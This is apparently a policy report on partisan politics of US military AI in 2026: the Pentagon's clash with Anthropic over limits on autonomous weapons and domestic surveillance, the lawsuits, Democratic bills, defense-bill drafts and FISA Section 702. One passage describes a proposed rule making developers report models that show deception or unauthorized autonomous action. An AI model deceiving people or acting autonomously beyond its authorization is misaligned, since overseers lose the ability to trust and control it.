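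The other parts of the pre-2026 agreement were also bipartisan. In February 2020, Trump's first Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, requiring it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. Biden's Pentagon then wrote all five principles into the 2023 directive. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and leaders of both parties helped choose its members. In its 2021 final report, the commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons because it doubted that Russia or China would comply.

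The commission did want the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. In 2023, Democratic representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican representative Ken Buck introduced a bill to bar federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Democratic senator Ed Markey introduced it in the Senate. The bill did not become law, and hardly anyone in Washington was proposing such a system.

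This agreement was real, but it was about procedure. The directive stayed in force through three changes of party in the White House, and officials of both parties defended it to foreign governments and campaigners who wanted a ban. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. A hawk could support the directive because it permitted the weapons, and a skeptic because it slowed them down, without either having to say what the military should never do. Jacobson and colleagues suspected a similar "pseudo-consensus" among state legislators.

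### From a contract clause to a presidential order

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic had already become the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, the contracts barred the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

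On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that ruled out such terms. The memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services. It also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The instruction applied to all vendors and did not mention Anthropic or autonomous weapons.

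Relations with Anthropic worsened that month. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic asked the Pentagon how it was using the model. Officials reportedly took the question to mean that the company might object to some missions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company never objected to any particular operation.

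Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24, and demanded that Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" term by Friday. By then, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies not supplying its technology to a new internal military network (Fortune, 2026). Amodei refused on Thursday. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the Pentagon had threatened to drop the company, label it a "supply chain risk", or force it to remove the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

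On Friday, February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation in a post soon afterward (reproduced in full in Jacob_Peacock, 2026, *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*). He wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have cut the company off from much of American industry.

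The formal decision, which Hegseth made on March 3 and Anthropic received the next day, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon work, so a contractor could keep using the model for other customers. Even so, Anthropic said the government had never before publicly given an American company this label. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

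### OpenAI's agreement

Late on the day of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. These sounded like the two limits the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for keeping.

The contract language OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but seldom human control, so that clause may rule out very little. Anthropic's prohibition did not depend on the Pentagon's own policy.

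OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than a contract clause. It said it would run the models on its own cloud systems and not on weapons, keep its own safety software, and involve employees with security clearances. It also said that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract referred to current law and policy. A few days later, after criticism from its own users and others, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance of Americans. Amodei noted that OpenAI had called its original announcement confusing.

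The Pentagon could accept OpenAI's terms and reject Anthropic's without contradicting itself, because OpenAI left the final decision to the government. But that difference does not explain why the Pentagon went beyond ending Anthropic's contract.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had acted under two laws. In California, it challenged the presidential order and a designation under a defense procurement statute. In Washington, it challenged the government's action under a 2018 supply-chain security law. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that this law sends such challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

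| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government-wide ban | April 8: left the Pentagon's exclusion in force |
| Main decision | Late August: designation was unlawful retaliation | September 25: exclusion was lawful, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

The Congressional Research Service described the April ruling as undoing the California injunction, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the wider ban remained blocked. MeriTalk explained that, in practice, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic while other agencies could keep using Claude.

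The two courts later disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On this view, the Pentagon was punishing a company for criticizing it. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the security rationale. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

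Republican appointees were on both sides of the D.C. decision. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that Trump appointed both judges in the majority, Katsas and Neomi Rao. Karen Henderson, who dissented, was appointed by President George H. W. Bush.

Anthropic's request for a rehearing argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that show no sign of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not yet decided whether to take the case on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it probably would. Morse based the forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch,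 which is a small number to generalize from.

### The June memorandum and the position in December

While the lawsuits continued, Trump turned the Pentagon's position on vendors into policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Crowell & Moring (2026) dates to June 5, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

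The memorandum itself bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" or to censor speech, and it makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts this with the administration's earlier directives, which avoided such restrictions. But a ban on unlawful surveillance does not address Anthropic's main complaint, which was about surveillance that the law allows.

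The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. No revised version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum also rescinded Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had prohibited removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons, one of the few flat prohibitions on military AI that any administration had written down. Its removal doesn't mean that the government now wants AI in those decisions, and other policies still cover nuclear command.

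Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organization to use far more autonomous systems. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials intend to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly operating by October 1. They planned to confer with Congress by December 31 about the powers the command needs. If Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo.

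### The argument over who decides

The Pentagon's case is about accountability to voters, who elect the president and Congress to control the armed forces and write the laws that bind them, but do not elect Anthropic. If each vendor could add exceptions to what the law permits, officers would have to plan operations around several companies' terms of service, and a company could reinterpret a vague phrase such as "mass surveillance" during a crisis. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either disputed use: mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement.

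The government added a second argument in court, about trust. I think it is stronger than the first because it does not depend on whether Anthropic's two limits were sensible.

A developer can change how its model behaves in ways the customer cannot easily see. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that does not trust a product can decline to buy it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. Swingle said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

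Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It objected to fully autonomous weapons for practical and possibly temporary reasons. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were not reliable enough to power them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on improving reliability. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, and its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

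Amodei also argued that "lawful" was too weak a standard because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and can do this for the whole population. The same argument applies to weapons, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets out a review process but bans almost nothing.

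The Pentagon's denials don't settle the matter either, because having no interest in a use today doesn't commit it to avoiding that use later. Some of its assurances also go beyond its policy. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the Congressional Research Service says the directive's requirement for human judgment does not mean a human must be in the loop.

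Both sides accepted that military decisions belong to the government. They disagreed over whether a supplier may refuse to take part in some of them. Companies can ordinarily choose what they sell, and the Pentagon can choose another supplier, which Amodei called its prerogative. Anthropic's position is strong on that point but weaker as a way of governing military AI, because one company's limit no longer applies when the Pentagon buys from a competitor.

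### Partisan language and earlier friction

The partisan language came before the ultimatum. Hegseth's January memo gave the "any lawful use" instruction in the same paragraph that declared diversity, equity and inclusion had "no place" in the department. In a speech in Texas that month, he rejected AI models constrained by "woke" ideology, according to ChatAI's *Hegseth Pushes 'AI-First' Military Strategy, Rejects 'Woke' Model Constraints* (2026). This linked limits on weapons to a cultural fight on which Republicans had already taken a side. It was also a change within the Republican Party, because during Trump's first term the Pentagon had promised to minimize bias in its AI.

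On February 27, Trump made the cue explicit by calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" (also quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*). Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has many supporters in AI safety. A Republican who had never thought about autonomous weapons could learn from these posts which side to take.

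Anthropic's public language was nonpartisan. Amodei called the Defense Department the "Department of War," as the administration did, wrote of "warfighters" and of defeating autocratic adversaries, and recalled that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also noted that members of both parties opposed the government's purchases of Americans' data. But in an internal post that leaked on March 4, he attributed the administration's hostility partly to the company's failure to donate to Trump or praise him. He apologized for the post's tone the next day and said it did not reflect his considered views.

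Well before 2026, the Trump administration was at odds with Anthropic and had reasons to distrust it that were unrelated to weapons. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. In 2025, he publicly opposed a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and Anthropic hired several former Biden officials. That October, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of stirring up fear to win regulations that would favor it. Anthropic's restrictions on domestic surveillance had also irritated White House officials before the Pentagon took up the issue.

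In response, Democrats mostly criticized the government's conduct. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, questioned whether political considerations were driving national security decisions. Others spoke of retaliation and overreach, words conservatives have often used against Democratic administrations. Several Democrats soon proposed putting limits like Anthropic's into law. By then, a Republican who supported such a limit risked appearing to side with a company the president had denounced.

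### Dissenters on both sides

Some Republicans objected anyway. Senator Thom Tillis, who was not seeking reelection, criticized the Pentagon for conducting the dispute in public and said the government should listen when a company turns down business because it fears the consequences. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate's defense committees privately urged both sides to settle. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House in 2025, called the designation an attempt at "corporate murder".

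These critics mostly defended a company's right to refuse a contract. Few of them endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons, so their dissent is stronger evidence that Republicans disagreed about how to treat Anthropic than of what they thought of its limits. Other conservatives supported the Pentagon. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) presented the September decision as confirming that the military does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

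Some people who disliked the Pentagon's methods still did not want Anthropic to set the rules. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who worked in the Justice Department under Obama, argued that Congress should set them, not the Pentagon or a company. Democrats who introduced bills in effect took the same position, even when they praised Anthropic. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that the country should think about military AI in a "deliberative manner" before rushing into it. Amodei has also said that Congress should eventually decide.

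### Weapons, the company and the president

Disagreement about weapons seems to explain the smaller part of the division. Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and the Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the military was using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. In their posts of February 27, Trump and Hegseth attacked the company for its politics and for presuming to set terms, but neither argued that current AI was reliable enough to choose targets.

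There was also a real policy dispute over whether vendors may restrict lawful uses. Hegseth's January instruction covered every company and came before the ultimatum, and the June memorandum extended the principle beyond Anthropic. Another company that insisted on the same wording would probably have lost its contract too. It is much less clear that the president would have denounced that company or that the Pentagon would have called it a security risk. Anthropic's history with the administration is a plausible reason for the harsher treatment, but no other company refused the same terms, so there is no direct comparison.

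Democratic state legislators were already much warier of autonomous weapons than Republican ones when Jacobson and colleagues surveyed them. The events of 2026 then linked that difference to a particular company, a president and a set of slogans.

A revision of Directive 3000.09 would show more clearly than the quarrel with Anthropic how far the parties disagree about the weapons themselves. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to give its reasons. Members of both parties would then have to respond to a text about human judgment and senior review.

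## Has Congress divided by party over military AI?

Democrats introduced all five of the main 2026 bills to limit the military's use of AI, and the parties have divided over the yearly defense bill as a whole. There is much less sign of a divide over human control of weapons, at least when the rules leave the Pentagon plenty of discretion. In June, the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put most of one of the Democrats' bills into its draft of the defense bill, less than four months after President Trump denounced Anthropic for keeping limits of its own.

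### Five Democratic bills

On March 17, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), 18 days after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The bill would ban the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also ban the department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a legal basis specific to the individual, wherever the data came from. This would cover the commercially purchased records that worried Amodei. Finally, the bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

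*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) describes the last prohibition as a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. The bill's wording is looser. It borrows the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09. It adds "supervision", which the directive doesn't require for every weapon, but a person can supervise a weapon without approving each shot. The bill would still constrain the Pentagon more than the directive does, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a law. It also refers to the directive as it stood on January 25, 2023, so a later revision would not loosen the rules for other uses of AI in these weapons.

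Only the limit on lethal force has a waiver. The defense secretary could lift the limit for a particular weapon for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. To do so, the secretary would have to certify to Congress that extraordinary national security circumstances require it, and that the weapon departs from its commander's intent no more often than trained human operators do in equivalent conditions. The second condition is about reliability, as is Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons.

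Slotkin also gave Republicans reasons to support the bill. Its text cites the administration's AI Action Plan and says the armed forces "must aggressively adopt" AI, and she spoke of winning the AI race against China.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York went much further on June 2. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the department from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, even ones that a person supervises. It makes four exceptions:

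- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode intended for autonomous use
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks and target only military objects, not people
- systems that intercept surface-to-air missiles
- autonomous systems that act on equipment without lethal or physical force, such as jammers

Because of the condition on semi-autonomous weapons, the ban would cover products like Anduril's Altius drone if they have a mode intended for autonomous attacks, even if the military never used that mode.

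Gillibrand's bill has no waiver. To field any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would need Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years. The Senate could not amend the resolution and could debate it for no more than ten hours, so it could pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. A party that controlled Congress and the White House could therefore approve a weapon on its own.

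On surveillance, the bill would bar the department from using AI to match a person's identity across datasets, map their routines or contacts, give them a risk score or build a dossier on them. It makes exceptions for cybersecurity, for specific and credible threats to the military, and for people who consent. It would protect only "United States persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) who are in the country, while Slotkin's bill would protect anyone there. On nuclear weapons, this bill would ban AI from selecting targets as well as from launching.

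Gillibrand also included a reporting rule more typical of AI safety bills. Developers of the most capable models would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and within seven days if they discovered dangerous behavior, such as deception or unauthorized autonomous action.

Gillibrand's concern about military AI came partly from the war with Iran. She had demanded a bipartisan investigation of a suspected US strike on an Iranian girls' school in February, which killed more than 100 children, and wanted to know whether AI had helped select the target (*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use*, Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

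Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced another bill, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona worked on one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The fifth bill came from Senators Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill. They introduced it on June 8, the day the Armed Services subcommittees began work on the Senate's defense bill, and probably wrote it with that bill in mind.

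This evidence of a party divide is weaker than it seems. The published texts of the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills list no cosponsors from either party at introduction, so the lack of Republican ones tells us little about what Republicans thought. Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary make exceptions, while Gillibrand's would reserve that power for Congress.

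### What Senate Republicans accepted

The Senate committee finished its draft in closed session on June 10. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the sections on autonomous weapons and AI largely followed the Coons–Reed bill and included substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. The Republican majority accepted these sections into the base text, the version the committee worked from. Five days before the committee finished, Trump had ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

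The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment but, unlike the directive, spells out some of what this involves. Weapons and AI systems covered by the draft would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators adequate data
- include a way to intervene or stop
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets
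- comply with international law, the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Kelly with adding a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

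The draft would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would require the Pentagon to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that three Democrats and one Republican had sought in 2023.

These rules have weak points. A weapon must be designed to allow supervision, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching when it attacks. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt to them, but Liang points out that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress agreed to that cut, the testing rules could have much less effect in practice.

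The draft also leaves out some of what individual Democrats wanted, including Gillibrand's proposals to ban the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets and to ban autonomous weapons generally. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. But the committee took this weaker language from Coons and Reed, so it is not clear that Republicans demanded it. The two Democrats may have left out stronger language because they expected Republicans to reject it, or because they didn't want it themselves.

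Much of the draft encourages military AI. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely supports the department's plans for generative AI and AI agents. It also provides for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Liang calls the command mandatory, while the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the bill as "permitting" it. A Republican could vote for the AI sections to speed up adoption, and a Democrat could vote for them to add safeguards.

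One smaller section had sponsors from both parties. Kelly and Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, proposed that the Pentagon study how using AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Soldiers who rely on software may lose the ability to do the job without it, and this concern about military readiness may explain why the section had a Republican sponsor. The section requires only an assessment, so it is weak evidence that the parties would agree on a restriction.

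### The House's lighter version

Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith, its senior Democrat, jointly released their drafts in May. The AI sections in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The update would also have to cover AI that helps plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to them or recommend attacks. This addition matters because the current directive is mainly about the weapons themselves, and software that recommends targets can influence who dies even when a human fires.

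The House draft mostly lists the subjects the Pentagon's policy must address and leaves the rules to the department. For example, the policy must include "realistic and combat-effective" requirements for operators to intervene. That could let the Pentagon require less human control over a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio link. Under another clause, the Pentagon would not have to suspend any current operation or program while it writes the policy. But Congress would receive reports on the policy every six months through 2032, including which systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended.

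The draft would also create a program for reporting AI incidents, including cases where a system operated outside its approved limits or could have caused serious harm. The program is similar to the Senate's repository, so committees in both chambers supported some form of incident tracking. A separate section sets a goal of making new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release.

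| Text | Lethal force | Domestic surveillance | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Human judgment and supervision required, with a renewable waiver | No AI monitoring without an individual legal basis | No AI launch or detonation |
| Gillibrand | Most autonomous weapons banned unless Congress approves them | Listed kinds of AI analysis banned, with exceptions | No AI launch, detonation or target selection |
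| Senate committee draft | Human judgment required, plus means of supervision and intervention | Less specific than the Democratic senators' other bills | No AI decision to launch or detonate |
| House committee draft, policy section | Pentagon writes new rules within a year | No limit | No limit |

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks any it finds, without an operator approving each attack. Slotkin's bill would probably allow it if someone supervised the drone, or if the secretary issued a waiver. Gillibrand's would forbid even a supervised drone without Congress's approval, because hunting tanks isn't defense against an incoming attack. The Senate committee's draft would allow the drone if it had the required controls, records and testing. The House draft would leave the decision to the Pentagon's new policy.

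The House committee's publicity didn't mention any limits. Its one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA* (House Armed Services Committee), presents the bill as carrying out Trump's agenda and accelerating technologies such as autonomous systems. House Republicans evidently saw more to gain from advertising new weapons than rules for them.

### Votes on the whole bill

Support for the defense bill fell between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027, but these votes covered the whole package.

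| Stage | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | Approved 55–2 | Approved 44–12 |
| House floor, House version | Passed 231–196 | Passed 216–212 |
| Senate floor | Passed 77–20 | Failed to open debate, 50–46 |

The Senate's fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027 votes aren't strictly comparable. The fiscal 2026 vote, reported in Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025), was on passing the bill, while the fiscal 2027 vote was a procedural one that needed 60 votes.

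The split on the House floor had opened by September 2025, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so AI can't explain it. *House passes $893 billion defense policy bill with war powers repeal* (Shane, 2025) attributes the split to fights over social issues. The larger drop in committee support came in 2026, when the Iran war and higher spending had given Democrats new reasons to object. The House also voted to write the name "Department of War" into the bill. These objections are enough to explain the drop without AI, although AI could still have changed a few votes.

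According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House also split over how to debate the bill, rejecting the proposed terms 198–224 on June 30. Those terms would have allowed votes on 312 amendments and attached the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an elections bill. Democrats hold fewer than 224 seats, so some Republicans must have voted no too.

The Senate committee's vote shows why whole-bill totals are misleading. The committee approved its draft, including the Coons–Reed language, by 18 votes to 9. It has 14 Republicans and 13 members from the Democratic side. If every Republican voted yes, nine of the 13 opposed a bill containing AI rules that their own leader had helped write. But they had other reasons to oppose *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would also change diversity policy and ban what it calls "males" from women's sports at the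 military academies.

The Coons–Reed language needed no separate recorded vote to enter the Senate draft because the majority had accepted it into the base text. This shows that Republican leaders on the committee were willing to accept it, but not how many Republican senators would have voted for it on its own.

### The text negotiated in December

Supporters of limits kept pressing their case even after the favorable June draft. On October 22, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called for "robust guardrails" in the bill.

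The Senate Armed Services Committee said the text its leaders released on December 8 came from the House-passed bill and its own draft. The full Senate had therefore not passed the committee's AI language when it entered the negotiations. Judging by the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), the House and Senate had not resolved everything by then.

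In the negotiated text released by the U.S. House of Representatives, four section headings in the procurement and research titles mention autonomy or AI. The sections cover standards for autonomous defenses against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, a pilot program on data security for AI systems, and a plan for drone-centered reconnaissance units. Judging by the headings, none would restrict the use of force or surveillance.

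Those titles don't show whether the June limits survived. The House committee had put its section on autonomous weapons policy in Title XV, among cyberspace matters, so any final version could appear much later in the text. It is unclear whether the negotiators kept the Senate's detailed requirements, the House's instruction to write a new policy, or neither. It is also unclear whether they kept the nuclear ban or the surveillance language.

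### Agreement in committee, or only on soft limits?

The June draft could mean that the parties still cooperate in committee when they can't on the floor. The Senate committee worked behind closed doors, where Republicans could accept a Democrat's text without appearing to side with Anthropic in public. Its members also share an interest in overseeing the Pentagon, whichever party runs it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, and the Republican-led committee's bill included limits on travel money for the defense secretary's office. Rules that require the Pentagon to keep records and report failures would give both parties more information.

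It could also mean that the parties agree only on limits that leave the Pentagon free to do most of what it wants. The previous year's defense law fits this pattern. Its notable AI provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI, include a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. Majorities of both parties in the House voted for the whole package. The 2026 Senate draft went further and would put detailed requirements for weapons into law, but it would still let the military build and use them.

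The nuclear ban is an exception, since it is an absolute prohibition that Republicans accepted. But hardly anyone in Washington wants AI to decide when to launch a nuclear weapon, so the ban would barely constrain the Pentagon. A ban on AI analysis of purchased data, however, could stop work that is now legal, and Gillibrand's ban on most autonomous weapons would interfere with programs the Pentagon is expanding.

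Cooperation in committee helps explain how a Democratic text got into a Republican-led bill, but the weakness of the limits explains more of what the bill included. The evidence is incomplete, because Coons and Reed chose moderate language before Republicans accepted it. A vote on Slotkin's surveillance clause would be a fairer test than one on Gillibrand's weapons ban, which some Democrats might also reject. Slotkin's clause has no waiver and would prohibit something the Pentagon says it has no interest in doing.

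## Is government surveillance a party-line issue?

Government surveillance divides both parties internally, and who is president increasingly determines which party trusts it more. A group of civil-liberties Democrats and libertarian Republicans wants to require a judge's approval for searches of Americans' messages, whoever is in power. Intelligence committee leaders from both parties usually oppose that requirement. Many other members have changed sides. In 2026, House Democrats narrowly supported a short extension of the main surveillance law, then voted almost unanimously against an even shorter one six weeks later.

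### How Americans' messages enter the database

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person. Elsewhere, the act generally requires the government to show a judge probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead submit a certification to a special court each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The certification contains rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching their messages. Once the court approves it, the government can order phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad. No judge reviews the individual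 targets, who numbered an estimated 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The targets have to be foreign, but they may communicate with Americans. Suppose an engineer in Ohio emails a supplier in Istanbul whom the National Security Agency (NSA) is monitoring. The NSA collects the engineer's email along with the supplier's other messages. Officials call this "incidental" collection, which means only that the engineer wasn't the target. If the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) later takes an interest in the engineer, an agent can search the stored messages for the engineer's name or email address. The agent needs approval inside the FBI but not from a judge.

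A warrant requirement would change only this second step. The NSA could still monitor the supplier and keep the emails. Before reading the engineer's side of the emails, the FBI would have to persuade a judge that there was probable cause to believe, for example, that the engineer was working for a foreign government. Most proposals make exceptions for emergencies, for people who consent and for some cyberattacks.

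Supporters of a warrant rule argue that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, should cover these messages however the government got them. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that officials shouldn't need a separate warrant for information they had already collected lawfully (NHPR, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 2026). Officials also say they often run these searches early in an investigation, to find out whether there is anything to investigate. This objection is more serious than Baker's because a warrant rule would prevent some of those searches.

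Two statistics come up constantly in this argument. One is the government's estimate, reported by Michigan Public (2026), that over 60% of the intelligence briefing the president receives each day draws on Section 702. That is a reason to renew the authority, but it has little bearing on whether to require warrants, since the collection would continue under a warrant requirement. The other is the number of FBI searches for Americans' data, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, a 34% increase that the intelligence director's office described as slight. People who trust the FBI can read these figures as proof that internal rules work, but skeptics will notice that the FBI still approves its own searches.

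### How agencies buy data without a warrant

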